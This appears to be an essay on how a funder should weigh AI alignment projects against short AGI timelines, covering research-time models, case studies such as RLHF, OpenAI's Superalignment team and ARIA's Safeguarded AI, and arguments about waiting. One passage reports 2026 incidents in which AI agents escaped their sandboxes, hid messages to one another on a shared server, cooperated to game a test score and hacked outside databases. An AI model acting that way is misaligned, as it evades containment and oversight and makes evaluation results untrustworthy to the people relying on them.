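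This argument depends on how much of alignment research has to be done in sequence, which nobody knows. Soares made up the 25-year figure and says his real view is more complicated. His historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where one would expect long chains of dependent steps. Engineering is often easier to divide among people, and if imperfect engineering methods are together good enough to keep AI under control, the long theoretical work may be unnecessary. Interpretability seems to involve both kinds of work. Many people can examine different parts of a network at once, but their progress may depend on someone finding a better way to describe what they see.

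A funder can treat the serial time as unknown too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the time needed for the longest chain of steps is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 100 years. The chance that five years are enough is then ln 5 / ln 100, or 35%, and hiring more people won't raise it while everyone follows the same route. A sixth year would add about four percentage points. This limit already includes the chance of finishing in time, so multiplying by the separate estimate of *t* would count that chance twice.

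More people could still help by looking for a shorter route. If the lengths of three routes were drawn independently from that range, there would be a 72% chance that at least one took five years or less. But the lengths are probably not independent. If goals in learning systems are hard to understand, all three routes may be long for that reason, and the chance could be much closer to the 35% for a single route.

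### What to infer from a failed approach

When an approach hasn't worked, the researcher may have chosen badly or the problem may be hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who can't tell which. At each moment, the solver divides a fixed amount of effort among existing approaches or accepts a penalty to think of a new one. A flawed approach never works, and a valid one succeeds sooner if the problem is easy. The solver wants a breakthrough as early as possible and learns only from whether one has happened yet.

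A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the beliefs change. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has a 50% chance of being valid. A year's work on a valid approach has an 80% chance of success if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard.

| What has happened | Problem is hard | Approach A is valid | Next year on A succeeds | First year on an untried approach succeeds |
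|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| A failed for a year | 61% | 35% | 8.1% | 18.5% |
| B then failed for a year | 71% | 39% | 7.2% | 15.0% |

B's failure makes A more likely to be valid, because a hard problem would explain why A hasn't worked yet. It still lowers the chance that another year on A will succeed, since progress on a hard problem is slow. Wu's equations allow exceptions, although he says this chance always falls. After enough work on A, a valid approach to an easy problem would almost certainly have succeeded already. Most of the remaining chance of success then comes from the possibility that the problem is hard, so further signs of difficulty can slightly raise the chance that another year on A will succeed.

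The untried approach's chance of success falls more than A's does, from 18.5% to 15.0%, so returning to A looks better by comparison than it did before B failed. This is why the best strategy in Wu's model includes returning to abandoned approaches. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, he would give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. When he doesn't know, he works on the first approach for a while, gives a second the same amount of time, and then divides his time between them before starting a third. He also spends longer on each approach as failures accumulate. The return can be brief. In one of Wu's examples, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on each of the first two approaches, then only 0.13 on both together before starting a third.

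The researcher eventually stops looking for new approaches if "hard" means impossible, but never stops if it means slow to solve, even when he would have refused to start on a problem he knew to be hard. After long enough without success, he concludes that all his existing approaches are flawed. He learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from working on a flawed approach, so his estimate of the difficulty moves back towards where it started, and a new approach becomes worth trying again.

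That is a poor argument for funding the mathematician forever. In Wu's model, the solver bears a cost for new approaches but not for his time, which has no other use. A funder could spend the next person-year on the monitor instead, so she needs a stopping rule that accounts for that alternative. The model also has no fixed deadline, but it reduces the value of later success at a constant rate, which could be read as a constant yearly chance that AGI arrives first. A chance of about 14.4% a year would leave 46% of a project's value after five years, the same share as on Kokotajlo's March distribution. Even on that reading, short timelines don't obviously call for changing approach more often. In the version with known difficulty, slight time pressure makes a very patient solver move on sooner, but heavy pressure makes him stay longer to delay the cost of a new approach.

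Under this model, the funder learns more from knowing how the failed person-years were divided among approaches than from their total alone. In the example above, two failed years on A alone would leave an untried approach with a 17.8% chance of success in its first year, compared with 15.0% after one failed year each on A and B. Failure across several approaches is stronger evidence that the problem itself is hard. If the earlier work on the mathematician's problem all used one framework, its failure should count less against a proposal that uses another. She may be slow to make such a proposal. Wu also shows that someone who bears the whole burden of new ideas but receives only part of the reward will stay with the old ones too long.

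## Judging whether the results will still be usable

Even if the mathematician proves her theorem before the deadline, which is unlikely, the funder gets no direct value from it unless developers use it and would otherwise have lacked it. The mathematician can judge this in advance, at least roughly, with three checks that correspond to the factors *r*, *a* and *c* in the formula for a project's expected value.

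### The three checks

The mathematician should first ask whether the problem exists in the systems developers are building. She has to assume something about those systems, for example that each has one fixed goal. The funder can ask her to state the assumption in a sentence and name an observation of a real system that would prove it false. If she can't name one, the theorem may be too far removed from real systems to help anyone build them.

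The second check is whether developers can adopt the result without giving up too much. Adopting it may take computing power or staff time, cause delays, or worsen performance, and alignment researchers often call the total burden the "alignment tax". The tax can be negative if a method makes the product better as well as safer. Some research produces nothing a developer could install, which is one of the complaints in the dispute over interpretability.

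The third is whether the result would have appeared anyway. Usually it would have appeared later, so the funder needs to estimate the delay. If a tool stays useful for ten years and someone else would have built it two years later, the project supplies two of the ten years, and *c* is about 20%. But *c* could be close to 100% if developers design the decisive system during those two years, and it is zero if nobody can use the tool until those years are over.

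### Szilárd and the chain reaction

People often cite the physicist Leó Szilárd as someone who predicted a dangerous technology years ahead and acted in time to reduce the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a case study in which Katja Grace examined whether that story is true and what people worried about advanced AI might learn from it.

Szilárd patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. He had no timetable, but he feared that Germany would get one first. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how the patent was meant to help, since patents usually make ideas more public. Szilárd had assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret. Grace concluded that he may have wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and that the patent achieved neither.

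The problem was real, but for almost five years, until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, nobody knew of an element that would sustain the reaction. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad that he hadn't begun searching for the reaction while in Britain, because his work might have led to a German bomb before a British or American one. A funder of early research should therefore also ask who else could use the result.

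After 1938 Szilárd tried to get physicists to withhold their most sensitive results. Many agreed, although it meant giving up credit for a discovery. But the plan needed all the leading physicists to take part, and it largely collapsed in spring 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Grace found that the paper's publication prompted several countries to start weapons programmes.

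Szilárd did better with a plan that needed only one government to agree. He persuaded Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter, dated 2 August 1939, asking for money for a large experiment. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt approved the funding and Szilárd began obtaining graphite and uranium. Working with graphite suppliers, he helped identify and deal with boron, an impurity that would have spoiled the experiment. The chain reaction worked in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

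It is much less clear that these efforts changed the outcome. Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Grace was more doubtful. She found that the letter led to an advisory committee on uranium, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the American programme's later acceleration. A 1941 British report probably had more to do with that. She also thought Szilárd's secrecy had probably slowed the German programme in expectation, but that programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilárd was right about the physics and the danger, so his case does well on the first check, but the value of his foresight depends almost entirely on the third.

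### MIRI's theories and its change of strategy

MIRI's 2014 agent foundations agenda had no deadline, since the systems it was meant for might be decades away. In 2017 MIRI added a separate set of projects that it described as relying much more on hands-on programming, and it kept most of that work private.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on those newer projects, which its leaders had been most excited about. It quotes Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as writing that the projects had "at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep focusing on them. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the institute would scale the projects back and look for approaches with better odds.

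MIRI's leaders blamed this failure on slow research progress, even though they had a strong incentive to find a kinder explanation. A lack of money doesn't explain it. MIRI had projected a 2020 budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million, and at the end of that year it called its funding situation good and ran no winter fundraiser. It moved much of its work to rural areas during the pandemic, but was largely happy with the new arrangements. Outsiders still can't tell whether the ideas were bad or the team pursued them badly, because so little of the work is public.

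MIRI continued its theoretical work on the 2014 agenda alongside the newer projects, and in 2020 it singled out two results. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames describes an agent by the choices open to it and the ways its environment might respond. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, extends probability theory to agents whose hypotheses don't include a fully accurate description of the world.

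Their users have mainly been other theorists. The UK research agency ARIA later funded Kosoy's work on "learning-theoretic AI safety", and by August 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed that project as closed. The companies that train frontier models don't appear to use either framework. Neither comes with a training method they could try, so nobody has shown that using one would be too expensive. It is also unsettled whether the problem exists in their systems. Real AI agents do pursue goals, but it isn't clear that a theory of idealised agents describes how. The agenda does best on the third check, since few other people were working on these questions and companies had little commercial reason to start.

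MIRI changed course again in January 2024, when its strategy statement put policy and communications ahead of research because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wound down its agent foundations team later that year. The leaders had changed their estimate of *t*, the chance of finishing before the deadline, but they hadn't found that the theory was false or that real systems lacked the problem. The mathematician's employer could likewise shorten its timelines in year three and end her project without learning anything bad about it.

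### Learning from human preferences

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. They wanted to let people give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula, and they set no date for commercial use. In their method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to get high scores from that network. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took someone less than an hour.

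OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, more than five years after the first paper. Other chatbot companies adopted versions of it. By July 2023, human feedback was one of three pillars of OpenAI's alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

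A funder in 2017 could easily have got the first check wrong. The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, but the systems that came to matter were language models. The method still worked on them because it assumed little about the system. It needed only outputs that a person could compare and a model that could learn from the comparisons.

The method also required little extra computing. For the largest model in the 2022 paper, training on human preferences took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 it had taken to train GPT-3 in the first place. OpenAI had to pay about 40 contractors to write and compare answers, but it got a much more useful product in return. Developers adopted the method because it helped them sell chatbots, whatever they thought of alignment.

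The same commercial appeal makes the method's counterfactual value doubtful. Other researchers had already trained agents on human ratings and comparisons, and any company selling a chatbot needed a way to make it follow instructions, so someone would probably have applied this kind of training to chatbots within a few years. Some critics also think the method did harm by making chatbots more attractive, which sped up competition between AI companies. Wide use is good evidence that a result passed the first two checks, but it doesn't prove that the result made the world safer.

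The method also has a technical limit because it relies on people judging which of two outputs is better, and they can't do that reliably when the work is beyond their abilities.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to deal with that limit in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve the problem of steering AI much smarter than people, and set itself a deadline of four years, or July 2027. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" over those four years and called it the company's "chief basic research bet".

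Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Instead, it drew on OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

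The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The first reading gives four times as much computing power as the second. The promise also covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, so the promised computing power would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. For example, if the total doubled every year (an invented rate), a constant allocation that began as 5% would be about 0.6% by the fourth year.

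The team did produce research. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023, it studied what happens when a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, as people might one day have to do. When a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own best. Other researchers have since built on the experiment, and Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the same line of work.

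This doesn't show that the idea failed, because the team lost its leaders and lacked resources. Nobody will find out whether it could have met its target with the promised 20%. Assuming that it would have succeeded is equally wrong, since ten months of work yielded a partial result on tasks that people can already judge.

The bet looked strong on the usability checks. The problem was real, since companies were already training models whose work was becoming harder for people to assess. A team inside OpenAI could expect its employer to adopt cheap and effective methods. Anthropic and others also had reasons to work on the problem, which lowers *c* somewhat. The checks would have missed what went wrong, because they cover the cost of using a result and the trouble was the cost of producing it. An internal team has less reason to worry about adoption, but its employer can also withdraw its computing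 power.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that expressly tried to anticipate the first two checks. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" for AI systems that control things such as power grids. Experts would use AI to help them write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of what counts as unsafe. An AI would then need a proof that its chance of unsafe behaviour stays below a set limit in every situation the model allows. A simple, trusted program would check the proof before anyone put the AI in charge.

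Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections. Sceptics said that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, that AI trained to meet such a specification couldn't compete economically, and that nobody would use it even if it could. ARIA planned to fund theory and software to answer the first, machine learning to answer the second, and applications to answer the third. By the end of the programme, now due in late 2027, ARIA hoped to show an improvement on existing operations in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

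The larger hope was that rival countries and companies would agree on the gatekeeper approach. Dalrymple concluded from a simplified game-theoretic model that this might be in their interest if the approach could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way.

ARIA dropped the machine learning part first. It had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, then give £18 million to one non-profit organisation. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for work running from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained why the agency had abandoned the selection. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose nobody. The last four or five frontier models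 had all exceeded his expectations, and he now expected that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would arrive soon "by default".

This failed the third check because ARIA had concluded that AI companies would supply much of the result anyway. The money was available, and ARIA still believed in the overall vision. It lost little by the decision because it hadn't yet awarded the £18 million.

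In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems such as power grids, although existing projects could finish. It said that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme had meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than giving people general access to a model, but a safer method reduces the danger less if anyone can get a powerful model elsewhere. In May 2026 Ammann added in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. Even if the mathematics was right, the political conditions for using it as first planned were disappearing.

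ARIA kept the theory and software and moved the £18 million to them. Ammann argues that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, so tools for proving it correct have become more useful. ARIA's programme will apply them first to cybersecurity. An earlier American military programme showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a manned helicopter, but producing the proofs took too much human effort for large systems. The AI progress that made the machine learning team unnecessary could also reduce that effort.

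It is too early to say who will use the results. Of the 22 theory projects that ARIA listed in August 2026, 15 were active and seven were closed, possibly because they had finished. Together, the projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write models, specifications and proofs. One application team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is working with industrial partners. Verified security software should reach users sooner than a system for a national power grid. After a first call for such software closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA began accepting proposals on a rolling basis, with work in eight-week cycles and a separate team attacking each finished system.

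The programme also changed directors when Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser. ARIA kept the existing contracts, funding and objectives for the theory and software, so this change did much less damage than the departures at OpenAI. But this account is ARIA's own, and any agency would prefer to describe a cancellation as a pivot. Independent evidence will have to come from adoption of the tools outside the programme.

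### What the cases can and cannot show

A funder can't work out a success rate from these five cases. They are all well known, and research that nobody used rarely becomes well known unless a famous person or organisation was behind it. How to count the cases is also arbitrary, since ARIA's programme could be one continuing project or three parts, of which one survived, one changed and one ended.

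Even a much longer list would mislead her if she counted every project that stopped as a failed idea. When patients leave a medical trial early, statisticians use what they observed up to that point but don't record the missing outcome as a death. Similarly, Superalignment's early end is weak evidence about whether the research could have succeeded in four years, but it does show that a company may not keep a team going for that long.

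The cases are more useful for finding questions a funder could have asked before paying.

| Case | What limited or ended it | Question to ask at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's secrecy effort | One leading physicist refused to take part | Does the plan still work if one important person says no? |
| MIRI's 2017 projects | Slow progress, by its leaders' own account | What would a usable result look like, and could an outsider recognise it? |
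| Learning from human preferences | People can't judge work that is beyond them | What must be true of the system, and of the people supervising it? |
| Superalignment | Its leaders left and the promised computing power never came | How much computing power will the team get each year, and who can take it away? |
| ARIA's machine learning team | AI companies seemed likely to build the same capabilities | Which parts would companies build for their own reasons, and how soon? |

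Hindsight makes some of these questions look easier than they were. In early 2024, a careful funder might have asked ARIA what frontier companies would build anyway and still received the wrong answer, because Dalrymple was surprised by how fast the models improved. But she would have known which forecast the £18 million depended on, and could have checked it again before the award. OpenAI could have answered the question about Superalignment's computing power in July 2023 without a forecast.

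These cases suggest that the monitor's team should say which features the companies that sell coding agents would not build for themselves, and spend the year on those. The mathematician should try to weaken her assumptions about how the system works, because she can't know what developers will be building in six years. If her proof needs an agent with one fixed goal, she could look for a version that needs only a system whose behaviour people can observe and test. That theorem might guarantee less, but it would be more likely to apply to whatever developers build.

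## Starting now or waiting until more is known

The mathematician could wait until she knows more about what developers will build, and the funder could keep her money until then. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long given the whole field roughly this advice.

### Hanson's case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson gave two reasons to put off work on a future technology: people will know more later, and the resources they save will have grown. To illustrate, he asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. He thought a field was worth building only shortly before anyone needed it, and that human-level AI was at least a century away.

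In his 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that detailed knowledge of how systems do concrete tasks has usually been the key to controlling them, and he doubts that anyone can do much with an abstract description. Before building a nuclear plant, engineers study which pipes and struts might break, alone or in combination, and change the design, but they need a particular design to work on. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. Owners already cope with managers who stop obeying them, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders.

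Waiting is dangerous if one AI could suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else, a scenario that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described and debated with Hanson for years. For Hanson, the danger depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. Suppose AGI is on average 200 years away but could arrive in a single jump at any time. It then has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, and Hanson told AI Impacts that a half-percent chance next year would be reason enough to act. If progress instead consists of many small steps, AGI would take about 200 years, give or take 10%, and people would see it coming. He thinks small steps fit the history of innovation much better, from locomotives to computer science.

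He thought some people should always be asking whether the time had come to work on the problem, and that 100 would probably be enough. They could set up a tracking system to alert everyone else. He also worried that years of early warnings would make the public dismiss a later one that was correct.

### When saving and waiting stop working

The argument about savings is much weaker when the deadline is near. At an illustrative real return of 3% a year, money left alone for a century would buy about 19 times as much research, but after five years it would buy only 16% more. A researcher can't save her labour at all, so if the mathematician spends a year on something unrelated, nobody gets an extra year of her work later. It may also be hard to hire enough skilled people at short notice, even with a large sum, so money held back until there is a warning could buy less than Hanson assumes.

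Early work can be necessary even if AI progress has no large jumps. A project can safely wait for a clear warning only if the time from warning to deadline exceeds the project's payoff time. The monitor needs about a year's warning, but the theory needs seven years, which even smooth progress might not give. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* ends by asking why early efforts should be a priority if AI progress isn't unusually lumpy. Long payoff times are a reasonable answer, but they justify an early start only on work that people can't speed up.

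### What the incidents of 2026 change

In 2022, Hanson wrote that no machine learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". But by September 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* had counted three major incidents in which AI agents got out of their sandboxes, the isolated software environments meant to contain them.

One was the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Agency and Agents*, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate sandboxes in May found that they could leave files for one another on a server meant for downloading software. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the server after a separate security incident, but its staff hadn't understood how the agents were using them. In July, agents in new tests found the same channel and used it to cooperate on getting a good score.

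These incidents largely provide the detail Hanson wanted for work on current agents, but only partly for theories about later ones. Investigators can study real agents failing at tasks where control matters, and the monitor's team can design against what those agents did. The mathematician gains less, because records of agents passing messages during a test don't settle whether a learning system keeps the goals it started with.

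They also show a weakness in waiting for signs. A sign appeared in May, and the people best placed to notice it erased it. A tracking system helps only if someone can recognise the signs, which may take expertise gained from early research.

The economist Joshua Gans had also wanted to wait for evidence of harm and then act firmly. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) concluded from the Hugging Face incident that the moment to act had come much faster than he had imagined, and that there were no good options. That counts against his earlier policy, since waiting should have left time to find good options. In November, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* took a calmer view of the same incident. Its two writers, who claim no special knowledge of AI, accept that the agents violated instructions and hacked outside databases, but see little evidence that they acted of their own volition. The writers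 think that new risks usually resemble old ones and that remedies are closer at hand than people suppose. Hanson could easily agree, because the problem appeared on a survivable scale and people can now work on it.

Hanson would have more trouble with the forecasts. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised to hear a researcher with broad experience of AI claim that the field was close to AGI. Demis Hassabis, who has that experience, now forecasts AGI for 2028 or 2029. Still, fast progress isn't necessarily lumpy. Hanson said he would be moved by evidence that a better architecture could suddenly make one team's system 100 times better than the rest, and several companies improving quickly at once is a different pattern. A funder could accept his whole theory of innovation and still decide to start now, because AGI is closer than Hanson thought.

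Hanson doesn't appear to have announced a change of mind. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which he still expected the world economy to begin a rapid transition "sometime in the next few centuries". His blog posts in September and October 2026 were mostly about cultural drift, but one was titled *Don't Other AIs*. That title hardly suggests he has changed his mind, though it doesn't show that he still stands by his 2019 dates.

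### Ord's five effects

Hanson mostly treats all early work alike, as something to postpone. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord distinguishes work that is more valuable when done early from work that is less valuable. Of the five effects he describes, only nearsightedness favours delay, because it can lead people who start early to work on the wrong problem.

Course setting is a reason to start early, because a community heading the wrong way loses less if it finds out soon. Ord gives the example of effective altruists building up specialists in one risk when they should be building up a pool of people who could work on any risk. Self-improvement, meaning a lasting gain in ability such as a degree or a better-run organisation, is also better done early because people then have longer to use it. If AI tools multiply their users' research skill, as they do in one model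 in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, expertise gained now could be worth ten times as much later.

Growth means using labour to get more labour, through investment, fundraising or recruitment. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours later, although a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. Serial depth favours starting long research early, but he was least certain about this factor because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

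Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and equally plausible that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the specific research to later decades. He had no data for either figure, and he suggested that quantitative models might improve on his qualitative account.

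### The same advice with five years left

Ord's advice relied on an Oxford Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts. The median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. For respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, the median date was 2050. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

The table applies his two guesses to closer deadlines. For illustration, it assumes that both effects build up at a constant yearly rate, one reaching a tenth and the other tenfold after 30 years. Values are relative to an hour of direct research done just before the deadline.

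| Years until the deadline | An hour of direct research now | An hour of growth work now | Advantage of growth work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 times |
| 12 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 2.2 times |

With five years left, the advantage of growth work is so small that an error in either guess could reverse it. Even recruiting that turned one hour of work into a hundred over 30 years would turn it into only about two over five years, and fewer if the recruits needed training first. Ord's median of 2038 is 12 years away, so on his current view growth deserves a good deal more weight than it would for someone who expects AGI in 2028.

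Serial depth becomes more important as the deadline approaches. A seven-year project can wait 23 years if the deadline is 30 years away, and five years if it is 12 years away. If the deadline is five years away, the project can't finish in time, and its whole value comes from the chance that AGI takes longer.

The assumption of constant rates is the weakest part of this calculation. Researchers may learn more about advanced AI from one year of studying capable agents than from the previous ten. If so, nearsightedness could still be a reason to wait a year even when the deadline is close.

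In 2026, 12 years after Ord wrote his essay, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum recommended it again and asked whether the community should have spent more of the past decade building up its funding, power, generalist expertise, size, and cohesion. One commenter hesitated to question a marked success, but thought the community lacked the talent and power that big problems demand and had repeatedly drained resources from things that were helping it grow. Another wished it had invested more in the kind of growth that the School for Moral Ambition pursues. A third based their answer largely on the view that people with short timelines have too much influence on the discussion. That fits the table, because the value of growth depends on how long it has to compound.

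These few opinions come from people already in the movement, so they can't settle whether Ord was right. The direct research of those years also had mixed results. Companies adopted learning from human preferences but apparently not MIRI's frameworks.

### How much better late research might be

Paul Christiano suggested a figure close to Ord's in a 2023 comment on the LessWrong post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. He wrote that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. He thought he might well conclude in retrospect that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. He and Hanson therefore agree to some extent about what makes research productive, though they view the danger very differently.

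Christiano added that the average loss was smaller than tenfold, so some early work must be much better than most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten early projects are each worth a twentieth of a late project, and the tenth is worth as much as a late one. The average early project would be worth about a seventh of a late one, but the tenth project would provide nearly 70% of the total value. A funder who can recognise such projects in advance has much less reason to wait than one who can't.

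The period that counted as late in 2023 may have arrived. Researchers now have agents whose failures they can study, and Christiano warns that serious danger could come as early as next year. If that period has arrived, his comment is a reason to start work on current systems immediately.

### A test for a single project

Anyone deciding whether to start a project now can ask what she would learn within a year that would change her decision, and what she would lose by waiting that long.

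Delaying the theory by a year would move its payoff from seven years away to eight. The chance that the payoff arrives in time would fall from 71% to 67% on Ord's March distribution, and from 36% to 33% on Kokotajlo's. In both cases, the delay would reduce the theory's expected value by less than a tenth. The reduction would be larger if much of the remaining probability of AGI's arrival fell in the extra year, as it might under the November forecasts.

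What the funder learns has to be worth more than that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the theory is worth 3 if real systems have the problem it addresses and nothing if they don't, and that she thinks the two equally likely. She could also put the money into another project worth 1, now or in a year. Funding the theory now is worth 1.5. If she waits and finds out whether the problem is real, she can choose the better project, and after losing a tenth of the theory's value to the delay she gets

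0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.85.

If she waits and learns nothing, she gets 1.35. Waiting is therefore better only if she has more than a 30% chance of finding out within the year. If the delay reduced the theory's value by 30% instead of 10%, she would need more than a 90% chance.

She should also ask what would produce the answer while she waits. New agents will arrive regardless of the mathematician's work, and they may show whether its assumptions are realistic. But if nobody else is studying the conditions under which learning systems keep their goals, that question will be just as open in a year. And if she would fund the theory whatever she learned in that year, waiting would not help her decide.

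The case for starting the monitor now is much easier to make. Its team would know more about the next generation of agents in a year, but companies already run the current ones, and a monitor in use would record how they fail. Even Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was a fine time to work on concrete problems people already faced, such as computer security.

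## Whether to leave the work to AI researchers

The funder could also get faster researchers by waiting. If AI systems will soon do research many times faster than people, six years of the mathematician's effort might bring her result forward by only a few months. The funder could spend the money on something else and give the problem to AI later. Astronomers once analyzed a similar trade-off for computers.

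### How a later start can finish sooner

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from December 1999, asked when someone with a long calculation should buy a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months and that the buyer never upgrades. If a calculation would take *N* months on today's machine, someone who waits *s* months and then buys a faster one will finish after

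*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

months. The first term is the wait and the second is the running time, which shrinks as the wait grows. Waiting pays only if each extra month of delay cuts the running time by more than a month, which is true at the outset only for calculations that would take more than 26 months today. The buyer of a machine for a longer calculation should wait until a new one could do it in 26 months. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months today finishes 3.25 months earlier if the buyer first waits a year. Gottbrath and colleagues suggest spending such waits at the beach.

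A research team can do better than this buyer, because it can adopt each new AI tool as it arrives. Starting later then never finishes sooner, but it may cost very little. Suppose, as an illustration, that a project needs 10 years of work at today's human pace and that AI doubles the speed of research every year. The speed after *t* years is 2^*t* times today's, so a team that starts after *s* years and finishes at *T* does (2^*T* − 2^*s*) / ln 2 years' worth of work. Setting that equal to 10 gives

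*T* = log₂(2^*s* + 10 × ln 2).

A team that starts now finishes in about 3.0 years, and one that starts in two years finishes about 3.5 years from now. Two years of human effort therefore bring the finish forward by about half a year. The early team completes 4.3 of the 10 years' work in those two years, but with later tools the same work would take less than six months.

The yearly doubling is invented, but the answer doesn't depend on it very much.

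| Research speed doubles | Finish if the team starts now | Finish if it starts in two years | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years |
| Every four years | 5.8 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Every two years | 4.3 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Every year | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Even if research speed doubles only every four years, a two-year delay sets the work back by less than a year. But this holds only if the speed keeps growing. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting argument in a discussion of computer modelling, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Far less data supports a steady doubling of research speed than supported Moore's law.

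The half-year matters only if the deadline falls inside it. The chance that the deadline falls between 3.0 and 3.5 years after March 2026 is about 2% on Ord's distribution and about 7% on Kokotajlo's. Those figures are probably too low for this illustration, because AI that doubled the speed of alignment research every year would also help companies build AGI sooner. Still, the funder gets two years of the team's labour for something else in return, which could make a small chance of missing the deadline worth accepting.

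### Work that AI does not speed up

The calculation assumes that AI speeds up every part of the project equally. The result changes if two of the 10 years are work that AI can't speed up and that has to come first. For the mathematician, this might be deciding what "keeping a goal" means for a system that is still learning. If she starts now, she finishes that part in two years, when much faster tools are becoming available, and completes the whole project 3.3 years from now. If she starts in two years, she completes it 4.4 years from now. Waiting therefore delays the finish by 1.2 years, about two and a half times as much as before.

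How much waiting delays the project depends heavily on the order of the work. If the two slow years come at the end, perhaps because people have to check the result, the project takes 4.7 years with an immediate start and 5.3 with a later one, so waiting again adds only about half a year. A researcher who expects fast AI help should therefore do the slow work that everything else depends on now and leave the rest for later.

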